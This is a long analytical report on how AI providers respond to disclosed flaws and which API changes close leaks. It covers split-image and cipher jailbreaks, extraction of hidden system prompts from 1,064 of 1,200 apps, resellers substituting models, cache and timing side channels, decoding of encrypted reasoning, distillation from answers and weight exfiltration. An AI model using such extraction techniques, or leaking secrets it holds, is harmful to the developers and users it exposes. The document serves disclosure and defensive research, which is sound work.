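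Rashid and Dasu decided to publish anyway, without the attack code. They argued that the flaw already existed in deployed systems, so keeping quiet would only delay the defences. Researchers usually justify deadlines this way, but the argument is weaker here than for a software bug, because 90 days may not be enough to repair a model's behaviour. The defence they proposed was extra safety training on divided pictures. In a small test on an open model, it cut the attack's success rate from 62.9% to 44.5% for the simplest version and from 55.7% to 45.0% for the strongest. A company with far more training data might do better, but it could not have promised a fix even if it had adopted the defence at once.

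OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 rejected the simplest version of the attack but was still vulnerable to the strongest. As with the repeated-word attack in 2023, a stronger filter blocked one method but not another.

### Leaked prompts and the developers who wrote them

Yang, Zeng and colleagues had many more people to notify. In their prompt-leak study, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), they tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and services from ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Outside developers had built the applications by writing hidden instructions for a model. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 revealed those instructions in response to adversarial queries. About half of the developers whose instructions leaked had told the model to keep them secret.

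The team reported every confirmed leak to the platform concerned, and all six acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem a medium-severity vulnerability and credited the researchers under their bounty schemes. The other four gave no rating, but Yang and colleagues say they recognised the risk, citing OpenAI's public statement that safety problems don't suit a bounty because they are not discrete bugs. That statement is general, though, and reads more like a reason for handling such reports outside the bounty scheme than an acknowledgement of this risk. Microsoft's published rules don't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability.

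The team also wrote to 368 developers who had published contact details, to notify them of the leak and to let them confirm that the leaked text was the hidden prompt. Without confirmation, the team counted a leak only if at least seven of ten attempts returned the same content and two researchers independently agreed. Many developers who replied were surprised because they had assumed that users could not see their instructions.

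Some developers removed personal information from their prompts or revoked passwords and keys that the prompts had exposed. The developer of a popular travel-planning application had put the key for a mapping service, Amap, in the instructions, and cancelled it after hearing from the researchers. Access secrets appeared in only 1.6% of the leaking applications, or about 17, but these cases were the most urgent because anyone with the key could run up charges in the developer's name.

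The platforms had announced no remedy when the paper appeared, and the travel application's prompt may well still leak. Cancelling the key ended the worst consequence without changing the model. A developer can do this in minutes, whereas the platform would have to stop the model from revealing a prompt that it has to process for every answer. Yang and colleagues don't say how many of the 368 replied or revoked a key, so the result shows that direct notice can work but not how often.

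The researchers also labelled the platforms A to F in their results, which show leakage rates from 81.0% to 93.5%. This protects the companies from a public ranking, but readers can't tell whether the two that rated the flaw as medium severity were any better at preventing it.

### Resellers who received no notice

Sometimes the recipient of a report doesn't want the flaw fixed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. Customers use them because they can be cheaper than the official APIs or work in countries where the official ones don't. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested three in detail.

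A reseller can charge for one model and serve another. The team tested 24 combinations of reseller and model with fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, and 11 failed. One service sold GPT-5 at the official price, but its answers matched those of a small open model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

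Zhang and colleagues told the official providers, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which models were affected and how the answers differed, and received partial acknowledgement. They also began writing to researchers whose papers were affected, suggesting that they check where their results came from or repeat the experiments on official APIs. They framed the letters as alerts, not accusations, and published no titles or names. When most of the papers were written, few people knew of the problem and no journal or conference required a check.

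The researchers reasonably chose not to contact the resellers, because a warning could have changed the services they were measuring. A reseller that knew about the test could have sent the researchers' questions to the genuine model and everyone else's to the cheap one. Private notice is also usually meant to give the recipient time to fix the problem, and a reseller that swaps models on purpose would have no reason to fix it.

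The reason for holding back weakened once the measurements ended in December 2025. The team still held back during a follow-up period and printed the services' names with most of the letters masked, so customers paying for the wrong model learned little they could act on. The masking does protect resellers from false accusations, since the fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions in a controlled trial where the researchers knew which model was answering. But the resellers had no chance to explain their results. All three passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the team suspects they were selling the real model with its reasoning turned down to save money.

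Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the paper appeared. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have caused the closures, since they had not contacted the resellers and found no evidence of a link. Their reports to the official providers could have contributed, because those companies forbid resale and can shut the accounts that resellers depend on, but resellers also often close for other reasons.

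### The cases side by side

The table adds the earlier reports about output probabilities, caches, traffic and encrypted reasoning. Time to publication starts from the first private report, except for the cipher study, where it starts from the reports of 20 May.

| Reported | Flaw | Channel | Reply | Change | Days to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2023 | Training data extracted from ChatGPT (Nasr and colleagues) | Draft paper sent to OpenAI | OpenAI discussed the details | Block on the repeated-word request | 90 |
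| December 2023 | Part of a model recovered from output probabilities (Carlini and colleagues) | Private notices | OpenAI approved tests and checked results | OpenAI and Google restricted the settings used | About 90 |
| Late 2024 | Prompt caches shared between customers (Gu and colleagues) | Private reports | At least five providers acted | Separate caches or clearer documentation | 60 |
| June 2025 | Topics inferred from encrypted traffic (McDonald and Bar Or) | Private notices to providers | Mixed; several never answered | Changes by OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft | About 150 |
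| April and May 2026 | Cipher jailbreak (Rivasseau), Anthropic | Safety mailbox, then individual staff | One researcher answered | Compulsory reasoning in a new model, cause unknown | At least 20 |
| May 2026 | The same, OpenAI | Web form | Within days | None reported | At least 20 |
| May 2026 | The same, Google | Reporting function in Gemini | None | Less detailed answers, cause unknown | At least 20 |
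| Summer 2026 | Encrypted reasoning read through a weaker model (Panfilov and colleagues) | Private reports | All providers acknowledged | Stricter checks on encrypted blocks | Published after the changes |
| 2026 | Split-image jailbreak (Rashid and Dasu) | Official disclosure channels | None at last revision | None linked to the report | About 90 offered |
| By 2026 | Leaked prompts (Yang and colleagues) | Reports to six platforms; messages to 368 developers | All platforms acknowledged | Some developers revoked keys; no platform remedy announced | Not given |
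| By 2026 | Resold models (Zhang and colleagues) | Official providers and paper authors, not resellers | Partial acknowledgement | None linked to the report | Not given |

### Ordinary bugs in the same services

AI companies also receive reports of ordinary software flaws, which engineers can fix by correcting code. Three examples from 2026 are the "Claudy Day" chain of flaws in Anthropic's chat website, Claude.ai, in March; a report from the security company Hacktron to OpenAI in September; and a set of bugs in LiteLLM in October. LiteLLM is free gateway software that a company can install to send requests to many providers.

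The LiteLLM bugs have CVE numbers and a fixed version, so anyone who runs the software can check their version and update if needed. Users of Claude.ai and OpenAI's services have no version to check and must rely on what the company or whoever found the flaw says about the fix.

This makes success easier to see in software that people install. Comparing well-documented bugs in LiteLLM with poorly documented behaviour in a hosted model therefore partly measures how well each is documented. The ordinary flaws in Claude.ai and OpenAI's services are a fairer comparison with jailbreaks, since the same companies receive both kinds of report.

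### Whether discrete bugs get fixed and behaviour gets silence

The table gives some support to the idea that providers fix discrete bugs and ignore flaws in behaviour. When researchers identified a particular setting, cache or missing check, at least one major provider changed it. No company attributed a platform change to a report about jailbreaks or leaked prompts. OpenAI's 2023 block is the nearest exception, but it stopped one request and left the memorised data in place.

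The claim about silence holds up less well. OpenAI answered the cipher report within days, and all six platforms acknowledged the leaked prompts, but companies ignored reports of definite flaws. Anthropic and three others did not answer six weeks of messages about token lengths in 2024, and OpenRouter left its shared cache in place. In either group, a reply is a poor predictor of what happens next.

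Demonstrated harm also seems to matter. Matthew Green's report about encrypted reasoning blocks in May 2026 led to no fix, but the providers acted within weeks when Panfilov's team reported the same weakness that summer. The flaw was equally discrete both times, but the second report included a working attack and other people's secrets. The prospect of bad publicity may also have helped.

It also matters whether the company that receives the report can make the change alone. A travel developer can cancel a key without asking anybody, but OpenRouter would have needed help from the providers behind it to separate its customers' caches properly. A platform that hosts somebody else's application on a general-purpose model is in a similar position, because changing the model to fix one leaking prompt would affect every other application that uses it.

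Defences against unwanted behaviour also tend to make a model less useful to ordinary users. Rashid and Dasu tested a defence that reassembles split images and screens the result. It cut the strongest attack's success rate from 55.7% to 6.4%, but the model's accuracy on harmless questions about several images fell from 79.7% to 33.1%. A provider is unlikely to accept that loss and may reasonably wait for its next model instead, though to the researcher this looks the same as neglect.

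### How long the changes took

Only a few cases give enough dates to compare. In 2024, most of the companies told about the token-length leak patched their systems within about a month. After the next report about encrypted traffic, in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI took about two months to make changes, Mistral three and Microsoft four. Google and OpenAI took about three months to restrict the settings that exposed a model's final layer. The weakness in encrypted reasoning blocks was addressed within weeks of Panfilov's report, but Green had reported it earlier, so it stayed open for at least two months longer than it needed to.

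OpenRouter had the longest delay. Fahey reported the shared cache in November 2025, and more than eight months later, in July and August 2026, another team found the same leak.

The time a fix takes probably depends more on how difficult the change is than on whether the flaw exposes customers or only the provider. The month in 2024 is consistent with faster fixes for flaws that expose customers, but the four months at Microsoft are not, even though Microsoft's own researchers had found the flaw. A provider can quickly add a field of random characters to a message, but it needs to consult people before deciding whether customers can do without a setting.

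Deadlines appear to affect the timing too. Google changed its logprobs settings after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI made its change shortly before the paper came out. McDonald and Bar Or allowed about five months, and the last company on their list acted in the month before they published. Project Zero found that fixes for installed software also tend to take as long as the deadline allows. But these few cases don't rule out that researchers chose dates by which they expected the work to be done.

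First replies are faster but less informative. OpenAI answered the cipher report "within days", close to its published target of three business days for security reports. Anthropic promises the same response time for reports submitted through its security bounty, but Rivasseau's report went to a different mailbox.

All these intervals are rough. Researchers may count from their first email or from when they sent the full technical details, which can be weeks later. They usually learn of a change by testing again, so the provider may have made it well before the date they give.

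### The biases of case reports

Nearly every account in the table comes from the researchers alone. They know when they contacted the provider and how it replied, but not what happened inside the company. Researchers can also describe the same case differently, as Green and Panfilov did over how the providers had judged Green's findings.

A paper also can't include what a provider does after the paper is finished. Rashid and Dasu promised to add any responses to their final version, so the two providers that had not responded in the earlier version may have done so since. A paper published three months after notification would miss work that a provider began in the fourth month.

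Published cases are a small and unusual sample. Few of the 140 or so reports that Google received in the first year of its rewards for generative AI can have become papers. Academic researchers choose flaws that affect several well-known companies, and conference reviewers favor attacks that work. Someone who reports one bug and receives a payment may never write about it. Published cases therefore probably overstate the share of large, hard problems and make companies look slower than they are with everyday reports. But people whose reports went unanswered may give up before they have anything to publish, which would make companies look more responsive than they are.

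Providers also make changes without announcing them. Developers discovered OpenAI's new treatment of logit bias when their programs broke, and Rivasseau noticed Gemini's shorter answers only by trying the attack again. A report that received no reply may therefore still have led to a change. But models change every few weeks, so some change will usually follow a report even if the report didn't cause it. To show that it did, a researcher would need the company's confirmation or a test narrow enough that unrelated updates would be unlikely to alter the result.

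Companies are justified in withholding some information. A company that explains how a new filter works tells attackers what to avoid, and details of an investigation may involve other customers. Support staff also can't be sure that a stranger who asks whether an attack still works is a researcher. Researchers withhold information for similar reasons. Zhang and colleagues kept their audit from the resellers, and Sun's team withheld the names of leaking gateways while disclosure continued. A company can still confirm that it has received a report, and later say that it has closed the matter.

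Providers hold the figures that would correct most of these biases. They could publish how many reports they receive through each channel, how long a first decision takes and how many reports lead to a change, counting jailbreaks and API leaks separately. Google's first-year figures include only some of this information.

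## Theory: which leaks an API change can close

Outsiders can often tell from how a change works whether it removes a leak, even without confirmation from the provider. A leak closes only when the replies an outsider receives no longer depend on the secret. If they still depend on it slightly, the outsider can usually make up for the weaker signal by sending more requests.

### Leakage in bits per request

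Information theory measures a secret in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so it takes 128 such answers to identify a random 128-bit key. An attacker guessing the whole key at once would face 2¹²⁸ possibilities, more than any computer could try. If a leak reliably reveals one bit of the key per request, the attacker needs only 128 requests.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give a lower limit on the number of requests. Suppose the secret is one of K equally likely possibilities, each reply leaks I bits about it on average, and the attacker accepts a probability ε of being wrong. The number of requests N then satisfies

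N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

For a 128-bit key, an error of 1% and one bit leaked per reply, the minimum is 0.99 × 128 − 1, or about 126 requests. If each reply leaks a hundredth of a bit, the minimum rises to about 12,600.

The paper also gives a simpler formula, log₂(1/ε) / I, and applies it to yes-or-no secrets too. That can't be right in general. If one reply settles a yes-or-no question with certainty, one request is enough, but the formula gives ten for an error of 0.1%. The two versions are compatible for long secrets.

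The experiments support the general pattern. Across seven models and three kinds of attack, including the extraction of hidden instructions, attackers needed about a thousand requests when they saw only the answers. With logits they needed about a hundred, and with the model's full reasoning a few dozen. For attackers who adapted each question to the previous reply, halving the leak roughly doubled the requests needed, as predicted. Attackers who worked through a fixed set of questions needed far more requests.

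A timing leak can carry more than one bit per request. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) derives a similar limit for shared prompt caches and shows that a reply's speed can reveal how much of the prompt matched, as well as whether any of it did. For a 4,096-token prompt, that could be up to 12 bits.

These limits are lower bounds on the number of requests an attacker needs. They don't show that so few requests are enough, and the leak per reply is hard to estimate for a live service, but they are still useful for comparing two versions of an API. The tests by Carlini and colleagues work out to 92 bits per request when an attacker combined logit bias with logprobs, and about 5 bits with logit bias alone. Forbidding the combination therefore makes the leak about 19 times slower but doesn't close it.

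### Noise averages out

Suppose a provider adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every logprob it returns, and an attacker wants to detect a difference of 0.03. A single reply is useless, because the noise is larger than the difference. But if the noise is new each time, the average of n replies has a standard deviation of

0.1 / √n

After 100 repeats this is 0.01, and the difference is three times as large as the remaining noise. After 10,000 repeats it is 0.001.

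The provider can instead fix the noise for each prompt, for example by calculating it from the prompt and a secret key. An attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times then gets the same wrong number each time, and the error stays at 0.1. The attacker can then reword the question so that the meaning stays the same but the noise changes.

Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues tested this in *When the Signal is in the Noise* (2018) against Diffix, a commercial system that lets analysts query a confidential database and adds fixed noise to the counts it returns. They wrote logically equivalent queries that each drew new noise. On four real datasets, they inferred a private attribute of at least 93% of the people, with 93% to 97% accuracy, using a median of 304 queries per person. A later version of Diffix, described in *Diffix Elm* (2022), restricts the query language so that analysts can't write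 the same query in different ways. A language model's provider can't do that, because customers may phrase a prompt however they like.

Fixed noise is also weak when the outputs for every prompt depend on the same secret. A model's final layer shapes the logits for all prompts, so an attacker can send thousands of different prompts, each with its own noise, and look for what the outputs have in common. Carlini and colleagues simulated fixed noise on logits they had already recovered. They varied the amount of noise but not the number of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection would remain against an attacker who sends many more prompts.

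A delay can avoid the problem if it removes the difference between two cases instead of blurring it. Yan and Zhang's system does this for prompt caches by holding back a suspicious customer's replies until 97% of uncached replies would have started. Cached replies and nearly all uncached ones then start at about the same time, so repeating the measurement gains almost nothing. The slowest 3% of uncached replies still start later. If cached replies never start that late, and right and wrong guesses are equally likely, each reply leaks about 0.015 bits. A safety margin in the system reduces this further.

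The delay makes the customer wait, but the provider's processors can handle other requests in the meantime. In the tests, the server handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as it did with separate caches. However, the design doesn't prevent leaks through reported counts of cached tokens, so the provider would have to withhold them.

### Work that depends on a secret takes a revealing time

Matthew Green's test, described on Cryptography Engineering, shows that a model can leak a secret through how much it reasons, even when its answers don't reveal it. Green put a secret byte in an application's instructions and told the model never to disclose it. The visible answers were the same whatever the byte was, but the model did much more hidden reasoning when a given bit was 1 than when it was 0. The difference appeared in the size of the encrypted block, the number of reasoning tokens and the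 time the reply took.

Green used 80 trials for the eight bits, or ten per bit. At that rate, a 128-bit secret would take about 1,280 requests. This estimate is rough, because ten trials per bit may have been more than necessary, while a longer secret requires more accuracy on each bit. To get all 128 bits right 99% of the time, the attacker has to get each one right 99.992% of the time.

Better encryption doesn't help, because the leak comes from the amount of work the model does. A customer who hides the token counts and turns off streaming still reveals the total reply time. Microsoft notes in its paper on encrypted traffic that this time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens the model writes. Green suggests that a model might have to check whether a request is allowed before reasoning about it, but adds that this check often requires reasoning too.

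The complete fix would be to make every reply take equally long. If nine replies in ten take 5 seconds and the tenth takes 60, this would raise the average from 10.5 seconds to 60. The provider would also have to show the same token count for every reply, so people with easy questions would pay as much as people with hard ones. Rounding the times up to a few fixed lengths adds less delay and expense but still leaks information. Even with only two possible lengths, a reply can carry one full bit if the attacker can make a 0 produce the short length and a 1 the long one.

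Research on ordinary websites suggests a compromise. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) showed that a system can keep leakage within any chosen limit by delaying its outputs, though the delays slow it down. The same three researchers later applied the idea to web pages, using a program between the server and the user that predicts how long each type of request will take and releases the response at the predicted moment. If a response isn't ready, the program doubles its prediction. An observer therefore learns something from the timing only when a prediction fails.

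Zhang, Askarov and Myers report in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that delays of about 30% kept the leak below 850 bits over 100,000 requests on a test page that needed 49 requests to load. The strictest setting nearly tripled the loading time. The limit on the leak grows with the logarithm of the number of requests, so ten times as many requests would raise it by only a fifth.

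That is much better than one bit per request, but 850 bits could still hold six 128-bit keys, so the guarantee would protect a long document but not a password. Reasoning models would probably fare worse than web pages, because the time they need varies more and is harder to predict from the type of request.

### A model has to read the text it keeps secret

Encryption keeps customers from reading the hidden reasoning that their programs send back, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can use it. The model then has the plain text while it answers questions from the person it is supposed to hide that text from. The same is true of hidden instructions.

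Hidden instructions can leak even if the model refuses to repeat them. Suppose the company that sorts email has a hidden rule that any message mentioning a refund is a complaint. Someone who sends the same message with and without the word "refund" and gets two different labels can infer the rule. Any useful instruction can leak this way, because it has to affect the answers to be useful.

If two differently worded rules always produce the same labels, the answers can't show which one the company used. A model that reliably refuses to quote its instructions can therefore protect their exact wording, including any trade secret in the phrasing, better than it can protect what the instructions do.

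*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) describes the hidden text as the input to a channel and the answers as its output. A well-chosen yes-or-no question can extract nearly one bit of information. Software that detects and blocks the most revealing questions lowers the leakage rate by forcing the attacker to use less revealing ones. Training a model to refuse has the same effect. Neither defence reduces the rate to zero while the model still uses the text.

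Keeping the secret away from the model closes the channel. The developer who put a mapping service's key in a travel planner's instructions could have stored it in a separate program. The model would call that program to get a map, and the program would use the key without showing it to the model. This works for passwords and keys, which the model doesn't need to see, but not for reasoning or instructions, which the model has to read to use.

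### Answers are training data

Even if a provider closed every side channel described so far, competitors could still benefit from its model by training their own on the answers it sells. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested how much of a model's skill an outsider can obtain this way. Panfilov's team cited this experiment as a reason providers encrypt reasoning, but the experiment's full results also show why encryption is only a partial defence.

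The researchers first trained a model to write plausible reasoning for a question when given the answer and a short summary. They used questions that an open model, DeepSeek's R1, had solved with its reasoning visible. They then collected answers and summaries for 10,000 other questions from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini for $173.28, and had their model fill in the missing reasoning. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the resulting data. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's scores on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, and JEEBench, which also covers physics and chemistry.

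| Training material for the small model | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| Reasoning rebuilt from its answers | 71.8% | 41.6% |
| Reasoning rebuilt from its answers and summaries | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| R1's own reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% |

Training the small model on the rebuilt reasoning instead of the bare answers raised its MATH500 score from 68.4% to 76.0%. This overstates the gain, because training on the bare answers had made the model worse. The rebuilt reasoning added 4.8 points to the original model's score. On JEEBench the gain was much larger, but training on reasoning from R1, an open model, worked just as well. R1 was about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, so in this case a competitor had little reason to copy the commercial model.

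Copying helped more when the outsider started with a weaker model. With a small version of R1, training directly on its reasoning gave 19.7% on JEEBench, below the untrained score, while using the small model only to learn how to rebuild GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning gave 31.6%. The MATH500 score also rose from 67.0% with 5,000 questions to 80.8% with 15,000, and commercial efforts could use many more.

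None of this proves that the rebuilt reasoning resembles the original. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), which studies a similar method, warns that a better student model does not prove that its makers recovered the original reasoning. The distinction hardly matters to a competitor who wants a better model, but it matters to the provider because a plausible substitute need not contain the private details in the hidden trace.

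A provider can make its answers less useful to a competitor. Withholding reasoning summaries cut the MATH500 score of a model trained on the answers from 76.0% to 71.8%, but it made little difference on JEEBench and would take away what many customers see of the original model's reasoning. The provider can also limit volumes and close suspicious accounts. But honest customers pay for correct, well-explained answers, and making those answers useless for training would make them worse for these customers too.

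### What no later change recalls

A change to an API affects only later requests. Traffic recorded before a provider added padding stays unpadded, and a company that trained a model on answers from another company's API keeps that model after losing its account. The encrypted blocks that Panfilov and colleagues decoded were already public when the providers changed their checks, so anyone could have copied them.

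Providers can make some of this material useless by retiring old encryption keys, and owners can do the same by changing leaked passwords. But people can't replace a leaked home address or diagnosis the way they can replace a password.

Secrets about a model fall between these extremes. OpenAI can't take back the final layers of ada and babbage from anyone who extracted them, but the layers lost most of their value when it retired both models. So whether a past leak still matters depends largely on how long the information stays useful, which the provider may be unable to influence.

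### Which leaks a change can close

A change closes a leak if an outsider would receive the same replies in two cases that differ only in the secret. If each reasoning block is tied to its account, the server discards account 417's block whenever account 902 sends it, whatever the block contains, so the reply is the same in both cases. If each customer has a separate cache, a rival's request takes as long as it would have if no other customer had sent the document. The only remaining connection is that customers share the same busy machines, which reveals very little about any particular prompt.

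Removing an API parameter stops the leak through that parameter. But the same secret may affect other parts of the reply, so the provider has to repeat the test for each part.

Carlini and colleagues sort their proposed defences into prevention and mitigation, and the division mostly agrees with this test. One exception is adding random columns to disguise a model's width, which they list under prevention. The real columns still affect the logits, and if the random numbers change with each request, an attacker can repeat a prompt and average them out.

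| Leak | Change | Effect | What an outsider can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading another account's encrypted reasoning | Tie each block to its account | Closes it | How long the reasoning was, from the size of the block |
| Finding other customers' prompts in a cache | Separate caches | Closes it between accounts | Prompts from colleagues, or from customers of the same gateway |
| Recovering logits through logit bias | Remove logit bias | Closes this route | The model's number format, if the API returns logprobs |
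| Recovering logits through logit bias | Forbid logit bias and logprobs together | Slows it about 19 times | The same logits, less precisely |
| Guessing a topic from encrypted traffic | Pad each message | Slows it | The number and timing of messages |
| Timing work that depends on a secret | Release replies on a schedule | Slows it | Short secrets |
| Questioning a model about hidden text | Train it to refuse | Slows it | What the hidden rules do |
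| Training on a model's answers | Withhold summaries and limit volume | Slows it | Whatever the answers teach |

Every change that closes a leak removes a connection the service didn't need. For example, one user's request doesn't have to depend on another user's cache or reasoning. The leaks that a provider can only slow come from connections that make the service useful. A model has to act on the instructions it reads, and harder questions take longer to answer.

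### Whether raising the cost is enough

A provider might reply that it is unreasonable to require that a leak be closed completely. All practical security depends on how much effort an attack takes, since even strong encryption would fail against someone who could try every key. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) defines the risk of extracting protected data by the number of attempts an attacker needs, written as 2ᵇ. If each attempt costs a cent, extraction costs about $10,500 when b is 20 and about $11 billion when b is 40, which is more than any attacker would pay.

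The comparison with encryption is only partly fair. Each bit added to a key doubles the guesses an attacker needs, but each bit added to a leaking secret usually adds a fixed number of requests. Slowing a leak therefore protects much less than lengthening a key does. Whether it protects enough depends on the secret's size and how long it stays valuable.

Slowing a leak can be enough when the attacker wants to steal a whole model. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who controls a server that runs the model, a much stronger position than an API customer's, and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. Their defence recomputes what the model should have written and flags answers that deviate too far, which leaves room for hidden data in less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model, this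 lengthens the theft from about a day to more than 200 days.

The leak stays open, but the provider gains months to find the intruder, and the model may be out of date before the intruder finishes copying it. An attacker who controlled many servers could copy it faster, so the defence works best alongside others.

The same slowdown would do little to protect a 128-bit key that leaks through the length of a model's reasoning. A 200-fold increase would raise the earlier estimate of 1,280 requests to 256,000. At a cent each, these would cost the attacker $2,560, and an account allowed 10,000 requests a minute could send them in under half an hour. A provider would have to slow the leak far more or prevent the model from accessing the key.

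Slowing the leak fails if the attacker needs only one bit. The rival with a copy of the merger agreement may learn from a single request whether anyone has recently sent it. The system that Yan and Zhang propose, like CacheSolidarity, lets a customer's first guess through. The provider could set the system to delay the first request too, but the reply to the rival would still depend slightly on what the law firm had sent.
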